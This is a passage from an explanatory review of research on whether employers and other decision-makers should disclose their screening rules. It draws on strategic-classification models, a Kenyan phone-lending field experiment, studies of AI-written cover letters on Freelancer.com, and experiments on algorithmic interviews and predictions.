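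These results don't carry over directly to the hiring model. Publishing the pass mark works because unqualified people can't raise their scores far enough to pass, but in the hiring model anyone can buy glasses. The error rate also leaves out how much the people hired produce. If every L type hired and every H type rejected counts as a mistake, and nobody gets an education under the opaque rule, then transparency at pair 2 raises mistakes from 20 to 60 per 100 applicants. It also raises the employer's profit from 0.20 to 0.30, because everyone it hires now has an education. The price of opacity would be negative there, even though the employer gains from transparency.

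### Telling applicants part of the rule

An employer can also reveal partial information about its rule. It might tell candidates which topics an interview will cover, for example, but not the questions. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) model this in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*. Applicants start with a shared belief about how likely each possible rule is. The employer names a set of rules that must include the real one, and applicants drop the others and rescale the remaining probabilities. They then change their features if the higher chance of passing is worth the effort.

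Their results can be applied to the same scores, where applicants still need 50 to be qualified and 60 to pass. This time, a guaranteed job is worth the effort of raising a score by 15 points, and applicants initially think the pass mark is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 80.

| What the employer reveals | Who raises their score | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody | Rejects 10 qualified people |
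| The mark is 60 | Those from 45 to 60 | Accepts 5 unqualified people |
| The mark is between 55 and 65 | Those from 50 to 65 | None |

If the employer reveals nothing, an extra point raises an applicant's chance of passing by at most one in 40 but takes effort equal to a fifteenth of the job's value, so nobody makes the effort. Once applicants know that the pass mark is between 55 and 65, each point in that range raises their chance by one in 10. Anyone who makes an effort therefore goes all the way to 65, which is worthwhile only for applicants who start at 50 or above. Announcing the range sorts applicants perfectly but makes them work harder than necessary. Those who already had 60 or more would have passed without any effort.

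The best announcement depends on which mistakes the employer most wants to avoid. Cohen and colleagues prove that publishing the exact rule minimises the number of qualified people rejected when the pass mark is at or above the true standard. Staying silent lets in at most as many unqualified people as publishing the exact rule. An employer that mainly fears bad hires therefore has some reason to stay silent, while one that is short of talent has reason to publish.

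If applicants' initial beliefs can take any form, finding the best announcement is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. The employer may need to exclude a particular combination of rules to bring the remaining probabilities to exactly the right level. The paper gives an efficient method for the case where applicants consider all the rules equally likely.

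Applicants in this model also take the announcement at face value and don't ask why the employer chose it. If an employer always announced a range of five points either side of the real mark, applicants would presumably learn to aim for the middle. Partial disclosure gives the employer in the hiring model little control, because applicants can acquire its proxy with almost no effort. If the employer named ten easy features that included the proxy, everyone would acquire all ten.

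### Rules that change over time

Applicants can learn from an employer's old rules even if the employer never publishes its current one. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies an employer that assesses one applicant after another and can change its rule each time. Applicants know all the past rules and respond to a weighted average of them. Each rule counts γ times as much as the one that followed it, where γ is between 0 and 1. Applicants respond almost entirely to the latest rule when γ is close to 0, and give all the past rules nearly equal weight when it is close to 1.

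Suppose qualified applicants can present either of two certificates, and some unqualified people hold the first but can't get the second. The employer has accepted the first for a long time and now switches to the second without telling anyone. If γ is 0.9, applicants give more weight to the old rule until the employer has used the new one seven times, so the employer could turn away seven qualified people who presented the first certificate. If γ is 0.99, it could turn away 69. Announcing the change would prevent all these mistakes.

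Shao and colleagues calculate how many mistakes the employer might make in the worst case. Their bounds use three other quantities:

- d is the Littlestone dimension, which measures how hard it is to learn the right rule when nobody manipulates anything. It equals the number of mistakes that the best deterministic method makes in the worst case.
- k_out is the largest number of profiles that one person can adopt.
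- k_in is the largest number of different starting profiles that can end up looking the same.

When the employer publishes each rule and people who can't pass leave their features alone, the worst-case number of mistakes grows in proportion to

d × k_out.

When the employer hides its current rule, the paper gives a method whose mistakes grow no faster than the smaller of the number of possible rules and

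d × k_in × k_out × ln(k_in × k_out) / (1 − γ).

The factor 1/(1 − γ) reflects how long applicants remember old rules. The k_in factor arises because applicants who can't pass may still change their features if they don't know the rule. The employer then can't tell what their original features were, so it learns less from its mistakes.

The paper also shows that some of these mistakes are unavoidable. In some cases, every deterministic method makes a number of mistakes proportional to the smaller of d/(1 − γ) and the number of possible rules. When applicants remember only the latest rule, the number can be proportional to d × k_in × k_out. Whether both penalties can apply in full in a single case is an open question. If applicants sometimes experiment, the employer's mistakes under two standard learning methods can grow without limit, even with only two possible rules.

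The bounds rest on the strong assumptions that applicants arrive in the worst possible order, the employer doesn't randomise, and changing a feature never makes anyone more qualified. They also require a rule that classifies everyone correctly even after applicants respond to it, and this condition fails for a proxy that everyone can copy. Since the bounds describe worst cases, an employer with ordinary applicants might lose much less by hiding its rule.

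Most of the harm in this model comes from changing the rule. If the employer found the right rule and kept it, applicants would soon learn it. Google repeatedly changes its search ranking to confuse people who game it, but the changes may also confuse the owners of good websites.

### How often disclosure leads to gaming

All these models start from a feature that people can manipulate. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that this is less common than firms and governments claim, even when they disclose a lot about their rules. According to these two legal scholars, whether gaming is possible depends on:

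- how closely the proxy is tied to what the decision-maker would ideally measure
- how easily people can change the proxy
- whether those changes lead to wrong decisions

They conclude that general claims about disclosure causing gaming are exaggerated, and that well-designed disclosure rules can often benefit society.

Glasses are a bad proxy on all three counts. They have no direct connection with talent, anyone can buy them, and they no longer help the employer identify talent once everyone wears them. Other features are safer to reveal. An applicant can't change how many years they have already worked, and practising for a realistic work test may make them better at the job. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose a proxy that was easy to game, so their model probably overstates how much information a typical employer would lose by disclosing its rule.

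But it may also overstate how much education the employer would gain. Revealing the proxy pushes H types into education because everyone can then copy the proxy. If the proxy is hard to copy, H types may not face that pressure, as in one of the equilibria with costly faking. Cofone and Strandburg's argument therefore weakens the employer's case for secrecy, but it doesn't mean that disclosure will make applicants more productive.

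Cofone and Strandburg (2026) later asked when decision-makers should have to disclose more even if gaming is a real concern. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, they treat the decision-maker as an agent that is supposed to serve the public interest but may use secrecy to hide bias or poor work. They propose examining what kinds of errors the decision-maker makes and how its decisions affect different social groups. Large differences between groups, or a lopsided pattern of errors, would create a presumption in favour of more disclosure, which the decision-maker could try to rebut.

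This could expose problems that the hiring model leaves out, such as a proxy that disadvantages a minority. But the number of errors can be a poor measure of a rule's overall effect. At pair 4, the opaque employer makes 22 errors per 100 applicants by rejecting 4 H types and hiring 18 L types, while the transparent employer makes 60 by hiring everyone. Transparency still raises total surplus from 0.77 to 0.90 per applicant, because 16 educated people whom the opaque employer rejected now get a job. They add 16 to output and spend no more on education than before. The 30 L types who get educated only under the transparent rule add 15 to output but spend 18 on education.

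## Evidence from experiments and hiring markets

The hiring model makes two testable predictions. Once an employer reveals its proxy, the proxy should stop predicting who is good at the job, and more applicants should invest in the causal feature, with the largest increase at moderate costs.

A full test would need several separate markets. Researchers could randomly assign whole groups of applicants to a hidden or a disclosed rule, offer them training at different prices, and record who acquires the proxy, who trains and how much each hire produces. Telling only a few individuals about the proxy wouldn't be enough, because they would acquire it and have no reason to train unless everyone else had it too.

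None of the studies closest to this test measured both gaming and improvement under both a hidden and a disclosed rule. The evidence on gaming is fairly good, but there is very little on improvement.

### Hidden and disclosed rules in Kenya

For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) ran a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They built an app that recorded over 1,000 aspects of phone use, such as the number of calls made. It resembled the apps many Kenyans use to borrow money, which base lending decisions on phone habits. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so the app paid rewards instead.

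In the first weeks, participants received a flat payment, so the researchers could see how people normally used their phones and which habits were associated with traits such as a high income. The app then paid for single behaviours, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call, to measure how easily people could change them. In the last stage, it offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to people whose phone use looked like that of a high earner, an intelligent person or some other type.

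Some participants learned only which type the app rewarded. Others also saw the formula and a calculator of what they would earn. In a 2026 appendix to the paper, Björkegren and colleagues give an example formula that paid 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. Nobody who had seen the formula for a type later faced a hidden rule for that type. The hidden version is very close to Wang's opaque rule, since people knew that the app used their phone habits but not which ones.

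The researchers tested an ordinary statistical rule and one designed to withstand gaming, which accounted for how easily people could change each behaviour. The table shows the typical error in the payments, averaged over all the types.

| Rule | Hidden | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Designed to withstand gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the ordinary rule's error by 23%. If an organisation switched to the more robust rule when it disclosed, its error would rise by only 9.3%. This supports the model's first prediction, although the proxies became less useful rather than useless.

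The changes in behaviour point the same way but are less certain. When people could see the rule, 75.4% of the estimated effects were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 38.5% when it was hidden. The rule for high earners, for instance, rewarded outgoing calls and penalised outgoing texts. People who couldn't see it made about 5 fewer calls a week than usual and sent about 12 more texts, while those who could see it made 14 more calls and sent 17 fewer texts. None of these four changes was statistically significant. Across all the rules, only 16.7% of the effects were both significant and in the rewarded direction when people could see the rule, not much more than the 14.0% when they couldn't.

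These results fit Wang's assumption that applicants can't deliberately match a proxy they don't know, but they fit less well with her assumption that everyone games a proxy once they know it. From people's behaviour in the earlier weeks, Björkegren and colleagues predicted that disclosure would more than double the ordinary rule's error, to $7.78. People probably gamed the rule much less than predicted, perhaps partly because the rewards were small. Under the rule for high earners, the average change in behaviour was worth only about 15 cents, and a job applicant would have far more to gain.

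People also differed in how easily they could game the rules. Changing their behaviour was about twice as easy for someone at the 90th percentile as for someone at the 10th. Wang's main model leaves out these differences, but Frankel and Kartik's model depends on them.

The app behind the 23% figure kept paying according to its formula after people had responded to it. Wang's employer hires last, so it would notice that the proxy had stopped working and ignore it. Phone habits explained less than 3% of the variation in either income or intelligence even before anyone had a reason to change them, and an employer could drop such a weak proxy and lose very little. The 23% is therefore the loss from publishing a rule and then sticking to it, which is closer to Wang's full transparency.

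The experiment can't test the prediction about education, because making more calls doesn't raise anyone's income. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, a 2020 version of the paper, Björkegren and colleagues wrote that their model leaves out behaviours that affect the outcome itself. Participants' rewards also didn't depend on one another's behaviour, so nobody had to find another way to stand out when the others learned the formula.

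An employer considering disclosure could still use this method, running similar small trials to estimate how much information it would lose by telling everyone its rule. The researchers predicted from the earlier stages alone that disclosing the robust rule would raise the error by 9.8%, and the actual increase was 9.3%.

Evidence of gaming also comes from outside experiments. The 2020 version cites work by Camacho and Conover on Colombia, where local officials learned the formula that decided who was poor enough for welfare programmes. The resulting manipulation was equivalent to 7% of the country's health and social security budget. But keeping a rule secret does not always prevent gaming. Björkegren and colleagues recount a news story about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study an African phone lender's decisions for several months, worked out the hidden rule, and took $30,000 in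 a day.

### When AI made cover letters cheap

A proxy can also lose its value when it becomes easier to fake. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies this using coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs with a price and a brief cover letter. The study covers the periods before and after AI writing tools became common. It uses a language model to score how closely each letter fitted the job, and click data to measure how long the applicant spent on it.

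Before AI writing tools arrived, a cover letter one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26, on a site where bids in the sample ranged from $30 to $250. Tailored letters took effort, and applicants who put in that effort were more likely to complete the job successfully. Once AI tools were common, employers were willing to pay much less for a tailored letter, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the person hired would finish the job. Among letters written with the website's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to come from applicants who had spent less effort on them.

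The model predicts this for a proxy that everyone can copy, but disclosure did not cause it. Applicants could presumably already guess that employers liked tailored letters. Writing one used to be easier for stronger applicants, as getting an education is in Spence's model. AI made it more like wearing a pair of glasses, which anyone can do.

Galdin and Silbert then estimated a signalling model on data from before the AI tools and simulated the same market without any informative letters. Compared with the original market, the changes were:

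| Outcome | Change without informative letters |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wage | −5% |
| Share of jobs that led to a hire | −1.5% |
| Workers' total gain from the market | −4% |
| Employers' total gain | Up by less than 1% |

Employers in this simulation hire less able people but pay them less, and the two effects roughly cancel out. Once letters stop signalling ability, workers compete on price, and the more able ones tend to need higher pay to take a job. Employers had little else to judge workers by, since visible details such as ratings explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. The hiring model fixes the wage, which rules out this competition. When wages can adjust, an employer may lose little from a failed signal even if nobody becomes more productive, so a small loss after disclosure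 would not be evidence that applicants had improved.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what happened when the same website launched its AI writing tool on 19 April 2023. The tool wrote a cover letter in one click, but only for people with certain paid memberships. Employers couldn't see who had used it. The data cover 5.8 million bids by about 283,000 people for 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, over eight months of 2023.

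Access to the tool improved the tailoring of letters by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using it improved tailoring by an estimated 1.31 standard deviations. People who had previously written generic letters improved most, so letters became more alike. Access may also have raised the chance of hearing from an employer by about 5%, but that estimate was not robust.

The market as a whole changed much more. The correlation between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, starting in the first month, although applicants had used the tool for only 16.8% of all letters. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so people who wrote their own letters lost out, like the natural glasses-wearers in the hiring model. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month earlier, may have caused some of the fall. The study estimated the tool's effect on individual applicants'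 letters by comparing people with and without access, but for the market as a whole it could only compare the periods before and after the launch.

Employers adapted quickly, and those who had recently hired for similar jobs reduced their use of cover letters most. Employers also relied more on the website's reputation score, which summarises a person's past work and reviews. The correlation between that score and receiving a reply rose by 22%. The score is much harder to fake than a letter, but it puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Similarly, an employer in the hiring model relies on education when it can no longer use the proxy.

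Cui and colleagues found no change in wages, hiring or job completion, whereas Galdin and Silbert's simulation showed lower wages and slightly less hiring. The two results may be compatible, because the simulation removed the signal completely, while the actual letters kept some of their value. The data also end about five months after the launch, which may be too soon for wages to adjust.

Effort may still have improved applicants' chances. Most people submitted AI-written letters with little or no editing, but the same person was more likely to get the job when they spent longer editing the draft. An extra standard deviation of editing time was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of an offer, about two thirds of the average chance for AI-assisted applications. This doesn't prove that editing helped, since people may have spent more time on applications for jobs that suited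 them.

Employers on Freelancer.com read the letters themselves, so these studies show how applicants respond to human readers, not to screening software. The employers changed their behaviour within weeks. Software might react more slowly, because an algorithm trained on old applications would keep rewarding tailored letters until someone retrained it.

### Signals that still cost something

If cover letters failed because they became easy to write, signals that still take money or effort should keep working. *Can Costly Signals Fix Hiring*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports that they did in two experiments on hiring platforms. One let workers pay extra to promote an application, and the other let them rent a badge showing they were available for work.

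Renting the badge raised a worker's chance of an invitation by about 4.8% each time an employer saw their profile. Two years after the experiment ended, when the badge was available across the platform, people who rented it were getting about 50% more invitations than those who didn't. Other differences between the two groups probably explain part of the gap, but employers evidently hadn't learned to ignore the badge.

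Everyone knew what the badge was for and anyone could rent it, yet it remained informative. That fits Wang's extension in which faking the proxy is expensive. However, the badge signalled availability rather than talent. Busy workers have little reason to rent the badge because they gain little from extra invitations, but untalented workers usually want the job as much as talented ones do.

### Deception in algorithmic interviews

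In the model, applicants game the proxy only after the employer discloses it. *From Opacity to Transparency*, published in *Information Systems Research*, found nearly the opposite in job interviews. Its eight studies, including two main experiments and a replication in a more realistic setting, compared interviews assessed by an algorithm with those assessed by people. Algorithmic assessment made candidates more stressed and more likely to present themselves deceptively. Transparency about the assessment reduced both effects, bringing candidates' behaviour close to what it was with a human assessor.

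One explanation is that people who don't know what an algorithm rewards try to look good in every way they can think of. Wang's model excludes this behaviour, because applicants facing its opaque rule can't improve their chances by exaggerating in general. If hidden rules already encourage a lot of deception, an employer has less to lose from disclosure than the model suggests. But an interview gives candidates many chances to exaggerate, while the only choice with glasses is whether to wear them. Transparency could easily reduce bluffing in interviews and still cause everyone to copy a simple proxy.

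Assessments did not necessarily improve when candidates were more honest. The second main experiment compared assessments by people alone, by people who could see an AI score, and by AI alone. The AI scores did not distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. People who saw the scores relied on them too heavily and discounted their own judgement, which limited the benefit of transparency. The employer in Wang's model avoids this problem because it always interprets what it sees correctly.

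The experiments do not directly support either of the model's main predictions, because they measured how candidates presented themselves and how assessors rated them, not whether anyone acquired a skill that would make them better at the job.

### Looking for improvement

Evidence that people become more productive when they learn what counts is much harder to find. In a survey from Kenya and Tanzania that Björkegren and colleagues cite, people gave the hope of larger loans as one of their top five reasons for saving money in mobile accounts. This could be improvement, since savings make people better able to repay a loan, or gaming, if they move money into the account just before they apply and take it out afterwards. The survey doesn't distinguish between the two and didn't compare lenders that hid their rules with lenders that disclosed them.

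The change on Freelancer.com is similarly hard to interpret. When employers began to rely more on reputation, workers had more reason to do good work and earn good reviews. This could correspond to H types getting an education after the proxy fails. But Cui and colleagues measured how employers used reputation, not whether workers put more effort into building it, and they found no change in how often workers completed jobs.

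Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, measured the outcome that an algorithm was meant to predict. They recruited 566 people online to play the borrower in an investment game. An investor starts with 10 units of money, each worth 10 cents, and can keep them or hand them over. If the investor hands them over, the borrower receives 30 units and can return any amount, including nothing.

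Before the game, participants answered questions about themselves without knowing what the answers were for. An algorithm used the answers to predict whether each person would return more than 10 units, enough to leave the investor better off. It was right about 63% of the time on test data. Participants then decided how much they would return under each possible prediction, before learning their own.

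| What the borrower knew | Favourable prediction | Unfavourable prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The investor had seen the algorithm's prediction | 13.45 | 9.13 |
| The investor had not seen it | 13.22 | 10.45 |
| The investor had seen a prediction by human experts | 13.77 | 12.03 |

Borrowers who heard nothing about a prediction returned 12.15 units on average, so disclosure moved people towards what the algorithm had predicted. The effect came mainly from wrong predictions. People normally inclined to repay returned 9.49 units instead of 13.73 when the algorithm had labelled them unlikely to repay, and people normally disinclined to repay returned 12.46 instead of 9.41 after a favourable prediction. As a result, the algorithm's accuracy was 19.4% higher when borrowers and investors both knew the prediction than when borrowers heard nothing.

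Bauer and Gill suggest two reasons. A prediction gives borrowers an idea of what is normal, which affects them even if the investor never saw it. An unfavourable prediction also gives them an excuse, because they can tell themselves that an investor who handed over the money anyway didn't expect much back. Borrowers were less willing to use this excuse when the prediction came from human experts, perhaps because an investor who ignored an expert seemed to be showing more trust.

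This result doesn't contradict the prediction that a disclosed proxy loses its value. Bauer and Gill disclosed a score after people had answered the questions, so nobody could change their answers to raise it. Their disclosure resembles the explanation that a rejected applicant can request under European law more than an employer publishing its rule in advance. Borrowers also couldn't invest in anything like an education.

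The experiment does cast doubt on a different assumption in Wang's model, that a worker's output depends only on talent and education. Under that assumption, learning about a score can't affect how hard someone works. If it can, an employer might get less out of people who learn they were hired despite a poor score, and more out of L types who learn they scored well. The effect would probably be smaller at work than in this game, which took about ten minutes and paid about $3. Employees have a contract and a reputation to protect, whereas these borrowers could keep all the money without consequences.
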